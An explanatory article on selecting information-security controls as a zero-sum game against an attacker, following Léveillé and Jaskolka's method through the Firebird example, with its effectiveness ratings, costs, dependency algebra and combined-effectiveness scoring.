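# Selecting security controls as a game against an attacker with ranked objectives

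## What control selection is and how it becomes a game

In security control selection, an organisation decides which safeguards, or security controls, to put into an information system. A control may be software that checks what users type into a form, a lock on a server room, or a rule that staff have to follow. Organisations usually have the money and staff time for only some of the possible controls, so they have to choose a combination. Léveillé and Jaskolka (2024), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Security Control Selection*, proposed treating that choice as a game between a security analyst, who picks the controls, and an attacker, who picks the targets.

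### Controls, catalogues and budgets

Most analysts pick controls from a control catalogue, a standard list that a government body or an industry group maintains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a widely used one, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), which practitioners call SP 800-53. Canada's equivalent was the catalogue in a set of guidelines called ITSG-33 until 31 March 2026, when the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Security and privacy controls and assurance activities catalogue* (2026) replaced it. The new catalogue follows the current revision of SP 800-53 and adds families of controls for programme management, personal information and supply chain risk. Léveillé and Jaskolka use the ITSG-33 catalogue in their examples, but their procedure takes the catalogue as an input, so its steps stay the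 same when the new catalogue changes the candidate controls.

In catalogues of this type, controls on one topic form a family with a two-letter code, such as AC for access control or PE for physical and environmental protection. Each family contains base controls and enhancements, which extend or strengthen a base control. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security uses system backup, CP-09, as its sample entry. An organisation that adopts CP-09 must copy its users' data, system data and documentation at intervals it sets itself, and must protect the copies. The first enhancement, CP-09(01), adds a test of whether the backups are reliable, and anyone who selects it must also select CP-09. The order of the entries implies no priority, so an analyst with a limited budget cannot choose controls just by working down the list.

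*A Scalable Game-Theoretic Approach for Selecting Security Controls from Standardized Catalogues* (Léveillé and Jaskolka, 2026) puts the number of controls in ITSG-33 at about 300. SP 800-53 is larger if enhancements are counted. The *Full Rev5 Control Reference* from FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, has 1,014 active entries in 20 families. Nobody implements a whole catalogue. Some controls are irrelevant to a given system, such as rules for wireless links in a system that has none. The rest take money to buy and install, or effort to write and enforce, and a project has a budget and a deadline. Without such limits, Léveillé and Jaskolka point out, the best answer would be to select every control.

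Cutting the list down by hand is hard because controls affect each other's value. When two controls protect the same thing, the second adds less than it would alone, and a control may be useless until another is in place. There are also many combinations to consider. Each optional control is either in or out, so *N* optional controls allow up to 2^*N* combinations, or more than a million when *N* is 20.

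Selection is normally part of a longer risk management process. NIST's *About the Risk Management Framework (RMF)* (2016) has seven steps: Prepare, Categorize, Select, Implement, Assess, Authorize and Monitor. Before selecting controls, analysts categorise the system and its information by how much harm a failure would do. They then select controls based on a risk assessment, so a selection method depends on the analysis that came before it. In later steps, the organisation puts the controls in place and checks that they work, and a senior official decides whether the system may operate.

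### What the controls protect

An asset, in the broadest definition in NIST's *asset* glossary entry, is anything that has value to a person or organisation. It may be a database, a radio link, a laptop or a firm's reputation. Analysts usually describe the protection that an asset needs in terms of three security objectives, which Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Data Integrity*, define as follows:

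- Confidentiality means keeping to the authorised limits on who may see or disclose information.
- Integrity means guarding against improper changes to information or its destruction.
- Availability means that people can reach and use information reliably and on time.

Some security objectives can matter much more than others for the same asset. A public timetable does not need to be confidential, but passengers suffer if somebody alters it or takes it offline. The method therefore scores protection separately for each pair of an asset and a security objective, such as "the integrity of the database" or "the confidentiality of the database".

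To know which pairs are in danger, the analyst needs a threat model, a structured description of what could go wrong with a system and which assets it would affect. Analysts can build one with a standard procedure such as Microsoft's STRIDE, whose initials stand for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the STRIDE model that Léveillé and Jaskolka give for a military sensor, an outsider violates the sensor's confidentiality by reading its outgoing data, its integrity by modifying the device, and its availability by smashing it. They assume that the analyst has such a model before selecting controls.

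### A game with two players

A threat model lists possible attacks, but an attacker chooses among them and tends to prefer targets that the defender has left weak. Game theory mathematically studies such situations, where the result of each party's choice depends on what the other chooses.

For example, a small firm might have one asset, its customer list, and be able to afford one of two safeguards, encryption or access checks. An attacker can steal the list or alter it. The numbers in the table are invented payoffs for the firm. Each shows how well the safeguard in that row protects against the attack in that column, from 0 for no protection to 1 for complete protection.

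| | Attacker steals the list | Attacker alters the list |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses encryption | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Firm uses access checks | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The game is zero-sum if the attacker loses whatever the firm gains, so a payoff of 0.9 for the firm means −0.9 for the attacker. The attacker's payoff could instead be 1 minus the firm's, so that the two always add up to 1. Conitzer (2016) notes in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* that constant-sum games are effectively equivalent to zero-sum ones, because the attacker still wants exactly what the firm wants to avoid.

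A pure strategy is a single definite choice, here one row for the firm or one column for the attacker. A cautious firm might compare the worst result in each row, which is 0.3 for encryption and 0.4 for access checks, and choose access checks. This rule is called maximin because the firm maximises its minimum. The attacker can reason similarly by comparing the firm's best result in each column, which is 0.9 for theft and 0.8 for alteration, and choosing alteration.

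These two cautious choices are not stable together, because in every cell of the table one side would gain by switching. If the firm uses access checks, the attacker does better to steal the list, which leaves the firm with 0.4. The firm would then prefer encryption, which gives it 0.9. Once the firm uses encryption, the attacker switches to alteration, which leaves the firm with 0.3, and the firm prefers access checks again.

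The players' choices would settle at a saddle point, a cell that is the lowest in its row and the highest in its column. There, the attacker has no reason to switch columns and the firm has no reason to switch rows. If access checks scored 0.85 against theft instead of 0.4, the bottom right cell would be a saddle point, because its 0.8 would be the lower number in its row and the higher number in its column. A more general concept is the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by changing alone. It applies to any game, including those where the players' interests only partly conflict.

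The original table has no saddle point in pure strategies, but it has an equilibrium if the players may choose at random. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each pure strategy. Suppose the firm uses encryption with probability *p* and access checks with probability 1 − *p*. Its average protection is then

- 0.9*p* + 0.4(1 − *p*) = 0.4 + 0.5*p* if the attacker steals the list, and
- 0.3*p* + 0.8(1 − *p*) = 0.8 − 0.5*p* if the attacker alters it.

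The first expression rises with *p* and the second falls, so the smaller of the two is largest where they meet, at *p* = 0.4, where both equal 0.6. The firm can therefore guarantee itself an average of 0.6 by choosing encryption 40% of the time, compared with 0.4 from a pure strategy. The same calculation for the attacker gives equal probabilities of theft and alteration, which also hold the firm to an average of 0.6.

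John von Neumann proved in 1928 that the two figures agree in every finite two-player zero-sum game. This is the minimax theorem, and the shared figure is called the value of the game. Roughgarden (2018), in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*, illustrates the theorem with rock-paper-scissors. A player who must announce a move in advance always loses, but one who announces only that each move has a probability of one third cannot be exploited. For larger tables, a computer can find the maximin mixture by linear programming, a technique for maximising a quantity under linear constraints. Conitzer explains that the Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are exactly the pairs in which the row player plays a maximin strategy and the column player plays a minimax strategy.

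Randomising helps the firm only while the attacker does not know which safeguard is running. If the attacker can find out by probing the firm's system before choosing an attack, the firm does no better than the 0.4 of its best pure strategy.

### From the textbook game to a forecast of the attacker

Léveillé and Jaskolka build a larger table of the same kind. Each row is a combination of controls that the organisation can afford, each column is a pair of an asset and a security objective, and each cell contains a number from 0 to 1 for how well that combination protects that pair. They describe the result as a two-person zero-sum one-shot game. It is "one-shot" because the analyst selects a single combination and the attacker commits to a set of targets. They acknowledge that the numbers do not translate directly into the attacker's losses, but argue that the game is zero-sum because better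 protection makes a successful attack correspondingly harder.

The analyst then writes down an attacker profile, an ordered list of what the attacker is expected to go after, and picks the row that defends best against it, rather than looking for an equilibrium or the maximin row. In the customer-list example, an analyst who expects theft would choose encryption for its 0.9 and accept 0.3 if the attacker alters the list instead. Game theorists call this a best response to an assumed strategy. It gives more protection than maximin if the profile is right, but can give less if it is wrong.

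Many other selection methods need the probability that each attack will occur or succeed, but Léveillé and Jaskolka argue that nobody can realistically supply these figures. They think an analyst can make an informed judgement about which parts of a system would attract an attacker more than others. This judgement only ranks the parts, so the method needs a rule of choice that uses only their order.

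Lexicographic choice is such a rule. It is named after the way a dictionary sorts words, by the first letter, then by the second letter among words that share the first, and so on. Suppose a traveller cares most about the number of stops on a flight and then about the fare. Two flights are nonstop, at $420 and $390, and a third has one stop and costs $150. The traveller rules out the third flight because it has a stop, then books the cheaper nonstop flight at $390. The $240 that the third flight would have saved doesn't affect the choice. A traveller who weighed the criteria against each other, and considered avoiding a stop worth $100, would have booked the third flight.

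Under this rule, the decision-maker does not have to say how much of one criterion is worth giving up for another. But later criteria matter only when the options tie on all the earlier ones, so any difference on the first criterion, however small, settles the choice. An analyst who ranks theft above alteration would choose encryption even if it scored 0.41 against theft and access checks scored 0.40, and the large gap between them on alteration would have no effect.

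### The method and its history

Léveillé and Jaskolka, of Carleton University in Canada, presented their method at GandALF 2024, a symposium on games, automata, logic and formal verification. Game theory was already used in computer security, for instance to assess networks and check hardware designs. They followed with a paper on the Control Selection Assistant Tool (CSAT), software that automates the search for combinations. They presented that paper at a second conference in 2024, and it was online by May 2025, according to Carleton University's *New Publication* (2025). In April 2026, the journal *Logical Methods in Computer Science* published an extended version of the original paper with a much larger worked case. The 2024 and 2026 papers use illustrative systems, which show how the procedure runs but cannot show whether it stops real attacks.

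The procedure has six steps, all of which fall to the analyst:

1. Identify the controls in the catalogue that could protect the system, including any that are mandatory.
2. Rate how effectively each control protects each security objective of each asset.
3. Assign a cost to each control.
4. Generate the combinations that respect the dependencies between controls and fit the budget.
5. Build the game matrix, with a row for each combination and a column for each pair of asset and security objective.
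6. Play the game, by ranking the attacker's expected objectives and choosing the combination that defends best against them in that order.

The 2024 paper's running example is Firebird, an illustrative Canadian government system. Financial analysts enter and view transactions through a user interface, and a database stores the records. Firebird has four candidate controls, few enough to work through every combination by hand.

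## Listing candidate controls and rating their effectiveness and cost

Firebird has four main assets: the user interface, the database, a central processing system and the 5G channel that connects the interfaces to that system. To keep the example short, Léveillé and Jaskolka suppose that one analyst is responsible for the interface and the database, and a colleague for the other two.

### Which controls make the list

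A control is applicable if it could protect the assets in any way from the threats in the threat model. The analyst goes through the catalogue and checks whether each atomic control (the smallest unit that can be selected on its own) would hinder one of those threats. The work is manual, but the control families shorten it. For example, an analyst worried about a smashed sensor can go straight to the physical and environmental controls. The loose test for applicability makes sense because including a weak control adds some work, whereas the method can't recommend a useful control that was left out.

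The analyst matches Firebird's threats to controls as follows.

| Asset | Threat | Objectives at risk | Applicable controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| User interface | Commands arrive from unknown sources | Confidentiality, integrity | AC-4 |
| User interface | Someone enters improper or malicious commands | Confidentiality, integrity | SI-10 |
| User interface | An employee freely uses and changes the interface's features | Confidentiality, integrity | AC-3, AC-6 |
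| Database | SQL injection changes or retrieves data | Confidentiality, integrity | AC-4, SI-10 |
| Database | An employee freely inspects the data | Confidentiality | AC-6 |

SQL injection means typing database commands into an ordinary input field so that the database runs them. The four controls work like this:

- SI-10, input validation, checks that what users enter has the expected form and content.
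- AC-3, access enforcement, stops users from doing things they have no permission to do.
- AC-4, information flow enforcement, restricts where data may travel within and between systems.
- AC-6, least privilege, gives each user only the access that their job requires.

Input validation is mandatory because the department that runs Firebird insists on it, and the other three controls are optional. Laws, industry standards and internal policies can also make a control mandatory, whatever the threat model contains. In Léveillé and Jaskolka's 2026 paper, the organisation requires eight controls for Ravenclaw, a fictional military system. One is a written access control policy, which the analyst rated as giving the system's battlefield sensors no protection. Mandatory controls still need ratings and costs, because they use up budget and may already provide some of the protection that an optional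 control offers.

Any gaps in the threat model also become gaps in the list. Firebird's model includes no threats to availability, so a backup control such as CP-09 is never a candidate, even though someone could wipe or encrypt the database.

### The ratings

In the second step, Firebird's analyst rates effectiveness using five labels that stand for numbers: Very High (0.9), High (0.8), Medium (0.5), Low (0.2) and None (0).

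| What needs protection | SI-10 | AC-3 | AC-4 | AC-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of the database | Medium | None | Medium | High |
| Integrity of the database | Very High | None | Medium | None |
| Availability of the database | None | None | None | None |
| Confidentiality of the interface | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Integrity of the interface | High | High | Low | Low |
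| Availability of the interface | None | None | None | None |

A control's effectiveness can vary from row to row. Least privilege rates High for the database's confidentiality, since an employee without access cannot read the records, but None for its integrity, where the only listed threat is SQL injection.

No label has a value of 1, because Léveillé and Jaskolka think it unrealistic for a single control to protect a security objective completely. Under the formula for combined effectiveness, any combination containing a control rated 1 would also score 1 for that pair, so no other control could add anything.

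The labels and numbers are adapted from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that scores the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10. The paper doesn't show how, but the numbers fit the CVSS severity bands divided by ten. For instance, CVSS calls scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high and those from 9.0 critical, and the analyst's top two labels are worth 0.8 and 0.9. Because CVSS rates flaws, it is not evidence of how well any control works. An analyst may use another scheme, such as the quantitative risk-reduction approach that NASA developed for its own projects, provided that every rating follows it.

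A rating of 0.8 is harder to interpret, but it makes more sense as a grade for how strong a control is against the threats it addresses than as the share of all attacks it stops. Three different threats endanger the integrity of Firebird's interface. Access enforcement addresses one of them and input validation another, yet both rate High, or 0.8. Since the two controls work against different attacks, reading 0.8 as a share would mean that together they stop 160% of attacks on the interface's integrity. But if the ratings are grades, a combination of controls can score well on a pair even when no control in it addresses one of the threats to that pair.

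### From labels to arithmetic

The five labels form an ordinal scale, so they rank controls without showing how far apart they are. An analyst may be sure that a High control is more effective than a Medium one but have no idea whether it is 1.6 times as effective. The method needs those distances because it multiplies the numbers to score a combination and adds them to score an attacker objective.

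Suppose one control rates High for some pair, and two others rate Medium. The method scores the two Medium controls together as 1 − (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.75, slightly less than the High control's 0.8. If Medium were worth 0.6 instead of 0.5, the labels would keep the same order, but the two Medium controls would score 1 − (0.4 × 0.4) = 0.84, more than the High one.

Adding ratings has the same weakness. Suppose the attacker is equally likely to target two pairs. If Medium is worth 0.5, a control rated Medium for both pairs totals 1.0 and beats a control rated Very High for the first and None for the second, which totals 0.9. If Medium is worth 0.4, the first control totals only 0.8 and loses. The analyst can't tell which value is right from what they know about the controls, so the only safeguard is to replay the game with other values and see whether the recommendation changes.

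A better scale would give each number a measurable meaning. Tavolato, Luh and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing the Effectivity of Planned Cyber Defense Controls*, based theirs on attack success. They listed 44 preventive measures and 147 attack actions, each action with a starting probability of success. They then rated each measure by whether it cuts each probability to zero, to 10%, 50% or 80% of its starting value, or leaves it unchanged. These reductions of 1, 0.9, 0.5, 0.2 and 0 nearly match Firebird's scale, but here a medium rating is defined as making the attack succeed half as often.

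The starting probabilities come mainly from 121 assessments in which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency looked for exploitable weaknesses in organisations that had asked for the service. But the reductions are the researchers' own judgement, and some are doubtful. For example, the researchers rate encrypted transmission as fully effective against keylogging, although a keylogger on the user's machine records keystrokes before anything is transmitted.

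Léveillé and Jaskolka would probably object to a scale of this kind because they doubt methods that need probabilities. But their own formula treats the ratings as if they were independent probabilities of stopping an attack, so the ratings still contain the uncertainty about success rates.

### What field studies have measured

Analysts mostly rate controls from experience, and field studies could correct some of their judgements. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) reviewed 18 studies, 11 from industry and 7 from universities, that compared security measures in real systems with the incidents that followed. The studies differed too much to average their results, so the review looked for measures that repeatedly ranked near the top. Reducing the attack surface (closing unneeded network ports, switching off risky services and configuring machines securely) came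 first, and applying security patches quickly came second.

Much of this evidence comes from insurance claims. *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* (2023), by the broker Marsh McLennan, matched firms' answers to a security questionnaire with US claims and incident notices from November 2020 to November 2021. It reduced every answer to yes or no. For each control, it divided the probability of an incident among firms without the control by the probability among firms with it. Tools that automatically enforce secure settings had the highest ratio, 5.58. The ratio was 2.92 for managing local administrator rights and 2.19 for a target of patching high-severity flaws within a week. Multi-factor authentication (MFA), which asks users for a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone, had a ratio of only 1.44, even when firms required it for remote access, administrator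 accounts and their most sensitive systems.

MFA looks far better in Microsoft's data. In *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?*, Meyer, Burt and colleagues (2023) studied business accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. Specialists reviewed a sample by hand, and the researchers scaled the results up to all accounts. They estimated that attackers had compromised 1.0071% of the accounts without MFA and 0.0079% of those with it, a reduction of 99.22%. Among 7,861 MFA accounts whose leaked passwords attackers had tried to use, MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with about 1% for an authenticator app.

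These two bodies of evidence would give very different ratings on Firebird's scale. A 99.22% reduction would rate 0.99, well above Very High. A ratio of 1.44 means that firms with MFA were about 31% less likely to have an incident, which would rate 0.31, between Low and Medium.

Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. MFA protects an account well against a stolen password, but a firm has many accounts, and an attacker can look for one without MFA or exploit a flaw that involves no login. Woods and Seymour suggest that patchy roll-out may explain part of the gap, and that Marsh's clients may face more capable attackers. They also note that a vendor testing its own product is unlikely to publish a bad result.

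Later claims data suggest that the quality of an installation matters a great deal. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each 25% increase in the share of workstations and laptops with endpoint detection software, which watches machines for signs of attack, was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Firms with phishing-resistant MFA were 9% less likely to be breached than firms with weaker MFA. A single rating for "MFA" averages over quite different products, so it is better to rate the version the organisation intends to install.

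In *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls*, Badva, Das Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) worked backwards from breaches instead. They took reports of 45 incidents from a security services company, drew each one as a tree of the events that led to the damage, and marked the points where a control would have stopped the attack. Cyber Essentials is a UK government scheme with five controls: firewalls, secure configuration, user access control, malware protection and security updates. The researchers concluded that these could have stopped most of the attacks early on, but that organisations also needed measures such as backups and monitoring once attackers had got further in. The trees are closer to what Firebird's analyst needs, because they link a control to a particular step of an attack. However, the researchers judged after the fact whether a control would have worked,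 and a collection of breaches leaves out the attacks that controls prevented.

### Why the evidence cannot fill in the table

An analyst can't copy any of these figures into Firebird's cells. The studies count insurance claims, compromised accounts or breaches, whereas each cell covers one security objective of one asset. The controls studied also differ from those in the catalogue. The closest match to least privilege (AC-6) in the claims data is managing local administrator rights. Its ratio of 2.92 corresponds to a reduction of about 66%, but in incidents of every kind across a whole firm, so an analyst can't use it to decide whether AC-6 should be rated High for the database's confidentiality and Low for the interface's integrity.

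Most of the figures are also correlations. A firm that enforces secure settings probably does many other things well. The ratio of 5.58 also depends on comparing the 96% of firms in Marsh McLennan's survey that said they enforced such settings with the remaining 4%. Researchers tend to study whatever is easy to measure from outside, such as open ports, so there is little evidence for or against internal controls like Firebird's. *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) says that a lack of good public data holds back empirical studies in general.

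Comparing the same organisation before and after a change gives better evidence of cause and effect. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) did this with dated records of new controls, and found reductions of only 4–9% at four financial organisations. The most likely reason is that strict regulation had already led them to adopt strong controls, so the new ones had less to prevent. The benefit of a control thus depends on what is already in place, and a rating from one organisation may not suit another.

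Marsh McLennan assessed each control in isolation, although firms tend to adopt controls together, and it warns that the ratios can't be multiplied or added. This is the most awkward limit for Léveillé and Jaskolka's method, which would both multiply and add the ratios.

The evidence is more useful for checking the analyst's ranking and for judging how unsure the analyst should be. The 2026 version of the method allows several ratings in one cell. For example, Ravenclaw's analyst enters both Low and Medium for how well security event logging protects the integrity of the sensors. MFA would be another obvious candidate for multiple ratings, because the evidence on it ranges from 0.31 to 0.99.

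### Ratings need a date

A rating made today may be wrong in a few years, because attackers look for ways around common defences. In NetDiligence's *Cyber Claims Study*, weak MFA heads the list of trends that its panel of forensic firms and law enforcement partners reported in the first quarter of 2026. The controls change too. According to Okta's *The Secure Sign-in Trends Report 2025* (2025), the share of workforce users with phishing-resistant, passwordless sign-in rose from 8.6% to 14.0% in a year. An "MFA" rating from 2022 therefore describes a different mix of products from the one on sale now. Some attacks bypass the old list of controls. Woods and Seymour give the example of AI-generated audio and video that impersonates a company's leaders, which none of the controls in their review would stop.

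A control can look less effective in the figures without having become weaker, because when few firms lack it, there is little to compare the others with. Help Net Security's *Cybersecurity signals* (2025) reports that MFA now separates safer firms from riskier ones less clearly because nearly all of them have it. The same may happen with other controls, such as target times for patching critical flaws. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) reports that the share of organisations with such a target rose from 53% to 89% between Marsh's 2023 and 2025 reports.

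Differences in method can also make ratings look outdated. Badva and colleagues found patching less prominent than earlier evaluations of Cyber Essentials had. Their study started from breaches, whereas a 2015 evaluation started from a list of 200 known software vulnerabilities, the kind of problem patches are meant to fix. If analysts record the date and the reason for each rating, their successors can tell which ones to revisit.

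### What a control costs

The third step is to give each control a cost, in any unit as long as every control uses the same one. Firebird's analyst uses units of effort: 6 for access enforcement, 5 for input validation, 4 for information flow enforcement and 3 for least privilege. All four would take 18 units, but the department has a budget of 15, so the analyst has to leave out at least one.

For Ravenclaw, the analyst sets the costs in dollars with the help of the system's designers. A physical protection policy costs $10,000 to write. Monitoring and tracking physical assets costs $100,000 because the organisation must buy and install equipment. Security awareness training is the most expensive control at $200,000 because staff must develop and deliver a course.

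The direct costs of a control are those that appear on an invoice or a timesheet. *Multi-Criteria Selection of Capability-Based Cybersecurity Solutions* (Llansó, Noteboom and McNeil, 2019) divides them into the costs of acquiring, integrating and operating the control and of training its users. A control that is cheap to acquire may be expensive to operate, so cost figures are comparable only if they cover the same period, such as the first three years.

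Indirect costs fall on the people who use the system. Two-factor sign-in takes extra time, which *Threat Modeling and Security Analysis of Containers* (2021) describes as a potentially significant cost for an organisation with thousands of employees. If it took each of 5,000 employees 20 seconds a day, the organisation would lose nearly 28 hours of work daily. Meyer and colleagues note that the added friction can also lock more people out of their accounts and make them less willing to adopt MFA. If staff avoid a control, it protects less than its effectiveness rating suggests. An organisation can reduce the friction by requiring MFA only from administrators and letting them stay signed in indefinitely, but this gives up some security.

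Llansó and colleagues score a safeguard's integration time and its effect on the organisation's performance separately from its cost, and let the security engineer decide how to weight each. Léveillé and Jaskolka's method has a single cost and a single budget. An analyst who wants to count lost performance must either convert it into the same unit as everything else or, before the game begins, remove controls that staff would not tolerate. Any indirect cost not handled in one of these ways counts as zero.

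The method also assumes that a combination costs the sum of what its controls cost individually. This assumption fails when a vendor sells several controls as a bundle. In Firebird, access enforcement and least privilege together cost 9, but if a supplier offered one product that did both for 5, all four controls would cost 14 and the department could afford them. Léveillé and Jaskolka acknowledge the problem but think it unlikely to arise unless the controls come from outside vendors, in which case the analyst can replace the sum with a different cost function.

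That answer is mathematically sound, but it may understate how often the problem occurs. Many organisations buy their security products, and even controls built in-house can share work, such as a single survey of who needs access to what. Combining products can also raise costs if they need extra effort to work together. The analyst has to find and price these cases before deciding which combinations fit the budget.

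## Building the affordable combinations and scoring each one

Firebird's analyst now has four controls, each with ratings and a cost. The fourth step is to list every combination the department could install, and the fifth is to score each combination on every pair of asset and security objective. Four controls are few enough to combine by hand, but Léveillé and Jaskolka write the rules as a small algebra so that software can apply them to longer lists.

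### From optional controls to combinations

The algebra began as a way to describe product ranges. One example in *An algebra of product families* (Höfner, Khedri and Möller, 2011) is an electronics company's range of MP3 players. Every player plays files and has an equaliser and surround sound, and some also record. The range is therefore the three fixed features combined with "recording or nothing", which gives two products.

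Léveillé and Jaskolka replace the features with security controls and the products with combinations of controls. Their notation works like this:

- Choice, written ⊕, means "one or the other". AC-3 ⊕ AC-4 offers two combinations, each with one control.
- Composition, written ⊙, means "both together". SI-10 ⊙ AC-4 is one combination with two controls, and the symbol can be left out, as in SI-10 AC-4.
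- The empty combination, written 1, contains no controls. Composing it with a control changes nothing.
- The impossible combination, written 0, is one that nobody could build. Anything composed with it also becomes impossible.
- An optional control is a choice between the control and the empty combination, such as AC-4 ⊕ 1. For a list of optional controls, opt[AC-3, AC-4] is short for (AC-3 ⊕ 1) ⊙ (AC-4 ⊕ 1).

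The two operators behave much like plus and times in school algebra. The order of the controls makes no difference, and brackets multiply out in the usual way. One difference is that AC-3 ⊕ AC-3 equals AC-3, because both options are the same control. Mathematicians call a structure with these rules a commutative idempotent semiring.

Input validation (SI-10) is mandatory for Firebird and the other three controls are optional, so the full set of combinations, *F*, is

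*F* = SI-10 ⊙ (AC-3 ⊕ 1) ⊙ (AC-4 ⊕ 1) ⊙ (AC-6 ⊕ 1).

Multiplying out the first bracket gives two combinations, SI-10 with AC-3 and SI-10 alone. The second bracket doubles these to four, because each can include or omit AC-4, and the third doubles them again to eight.

The analyst should enter each control only once, even if it counters several threats, as SI-10 does in Firebird. A second copy of SI-10 in the expression would add another 5 units to the cost and count the same protection twice. Höfner and colleagues allow repeated features because some products need them, such as a car with more than one wheel.

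### Dependencies between controls

Some of the eight combinations make no practical sense. Firebird's analyst has decided that access enforcement (AC-3) cannot work until the department has set up least privilege (AC-6). For example, someone has to work out what each job role should be allowed to do before a system can enforce permissions by role.

The algebra expresses this with a requirement relation, an arrow from AC-3 to AC-6 with *F* written above it, which reads "AC-3 requires AC-6 within *F*". This means every combination in *F* that contains AC-3 must also contain AC-6. The department may still install least privilege (AC-6) without access enforcement (AC-3). The requirement removes two of the eight combinations, SI-10 AC-3 and SI-10 AC-3 AC-4. It also raises the effective price of access enforcement from 6 units to 9 for a department that doesn't already plan to install least privilege.

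The larger Ravenclaw example has 17 of these dependencies, and Léveillé and Jaskolka give a reason for each. Most exist because a control needs a written policy first. Others are technical. Generating audit records (AU-12) requires an audit policy (AU-1), a list of events to record (AU-2) and a decision about what each record should contain (AU-3). Managing cryptographic keys (SC-12) requires encrypted transmission (SC-8), because without encryption there are no keys to manage.

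Dependencies can form chains. In Ravenclaw, adaptive authentication (IA-10) requires ordinary user authentication (IA-2), which requires an authentication policy (IA-1). IA-10 is listed at $40,000, but an organisation starting from nothing would have to spend $100,000 to get it. But ten of the 17 dependencies never rule out any combination, because the control they require is already mandatory.

Analysts can't assume that one system's dependencies hold in another. In Ravenclaw, access enforcement is mandatory and least privilege is optional, with no link between the two. Firebird's analyst considers one impossible without the other. Each judgement might be right for its own system. A wrong dependency is harder to spot than a wrong rating because the combinations it removes never appear in the game matrix.

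Höfner and colleagues also use the relation for other rules. A control may require at least one of several others, just as a car with an engine needs either a manual or an automatic transmission. The analyst can also make two controls exclude each other by declaring that having both leads to 0, the impossible combination. Such rules can greatly shorten a list. In the researchers' mobile robot example, excluding unreasonable designs, such as robots with both wheels and legs, cut the possible versions of the basic platform from 13,635 to 1,539.

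### Applying the budget

The analyst next adds up the cost of each combination and compares it with the department's 15-unit budget. The table shows the result for each of the eight combinations, using Léveillé and Jaskolka's numbering.

| Combination | Cost | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SI-10 | 5 | Combo 1 |
| SI-10 AC-4 | 9 | Combo 2 |
| SI-10 AC-6 | 8 | Combo 3 |
| SI-10 AC-3 AC-6 | 14 | Combo 4 |
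| SI-10 AC-4 AC-6 | 12 | Combo 5 |
| SI-10 AC-3 AC-4 AC-6 | 18 | Over budget |
| SI-10 AC-3 | 11 | AC-3 lacks AC-6 |
| SI-10 AC-3 AC-4 | 15 | AC-3 lacks AC-6 |

The five valid combinations become the rows of the game matrix. Combo 1 stays on the list even though it leaves 10 units unspent, because the budget is only an upper limit.

The 2024 paper is inconsistent about whether a combination may cost exactly as much as the budget. Its formal rule requires the cost to be less than the budget, but its text only requires that the cost not exceed it. The 2026 version corrects the formula to "less than or equal to". The difference doesn't affect Firebird, because the only combination that costs exactly 15 has already failed the dependency rule.

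### Scoring a combination

If a control has effectiveness *e*, it leaves a gap of 1 − *e*. A control rated 0.8 leaves a gap of 0.2, for example. To score a combination, the analyst multiplies the gaps that its controls leave for a given pair and subtracts the result from 1:

combined effectiveness = 1 − (1 − *e*₁)(1 − *e*₂) … (1 − *e*ₙ)

For the integrity of the user interface under Combo 5, input validation rates High (0.8), while information flow enforcement and least privilege both rate Low (0.2). Subtracting each rating from 1 gives gaps of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.8. Their product is 0.128, so the combination scores 1 − 0.128 = 0.872. Repeating the calculation for every cell gives the complete game matrix.

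| | Database: confidentiality | Database: integrity | Database: availability | Interface: confidentiality | Interface: integrity | Interface: availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combo 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Combo 2 | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Combo 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0 |
| Combo 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.968 | 0 |
| Combo 5 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.875 | 0.872 | 0 |

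Adding a control never lowers a score under this formula. Combo 5 contains all the controls in Combos 1, 2 and 3, so it does at least as well in every column. Combo 4 scores higher than Combo 5 only on the integrity of the interface. Unless the department wants to save money, the choice is mostly between Combo 4 and Combo 5, which differ in whether the third control is access enforcement or information flow enforcement.

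The rule that AC-3 requires AC-6 excludes the combination of SI-10, AC-3 and AC-4, which would otherwise just fit the budget. That combination would score 0.95 for the integrity of the database and 0.968 for the integrity of the interface, and none of the five valid combinations achieves both. An analyst who is mainly worried about tampering should therefore check that AC-3 really requires AC-6.

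### Where the formula comes from

Léveillé and Jaskolka adapted the formula from Defect Detection and Prevention (DDP), a method NASA engineers developed to manage risk in spacecraft projects. Cornford, Dunphy and Feather (2002) describe it in *Optimizing the Design of Spacecraft Systems using risk as currency*. A team lists the mission's requirements and the things that could go wrong, called failure modes. It estimates how likely each failure mode is and how badly it would damage each requirement. It then rates every possible test or preventive measure against every failure mode, and looks for the set of measures that removes the most risk for the money.

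*Requirement Risk Analysis in Software Development Projects* (2007), a tutorial from a University of Waterloo software engineering course, gives the same formula for combining measures. In DDP, each number is the fraction by which a measure reduces the likelihood of one failure mode. If one test catches half of all faulty welds and a second catches 80% of those that remain, 10% get through, so the combined reduction is 0.9.

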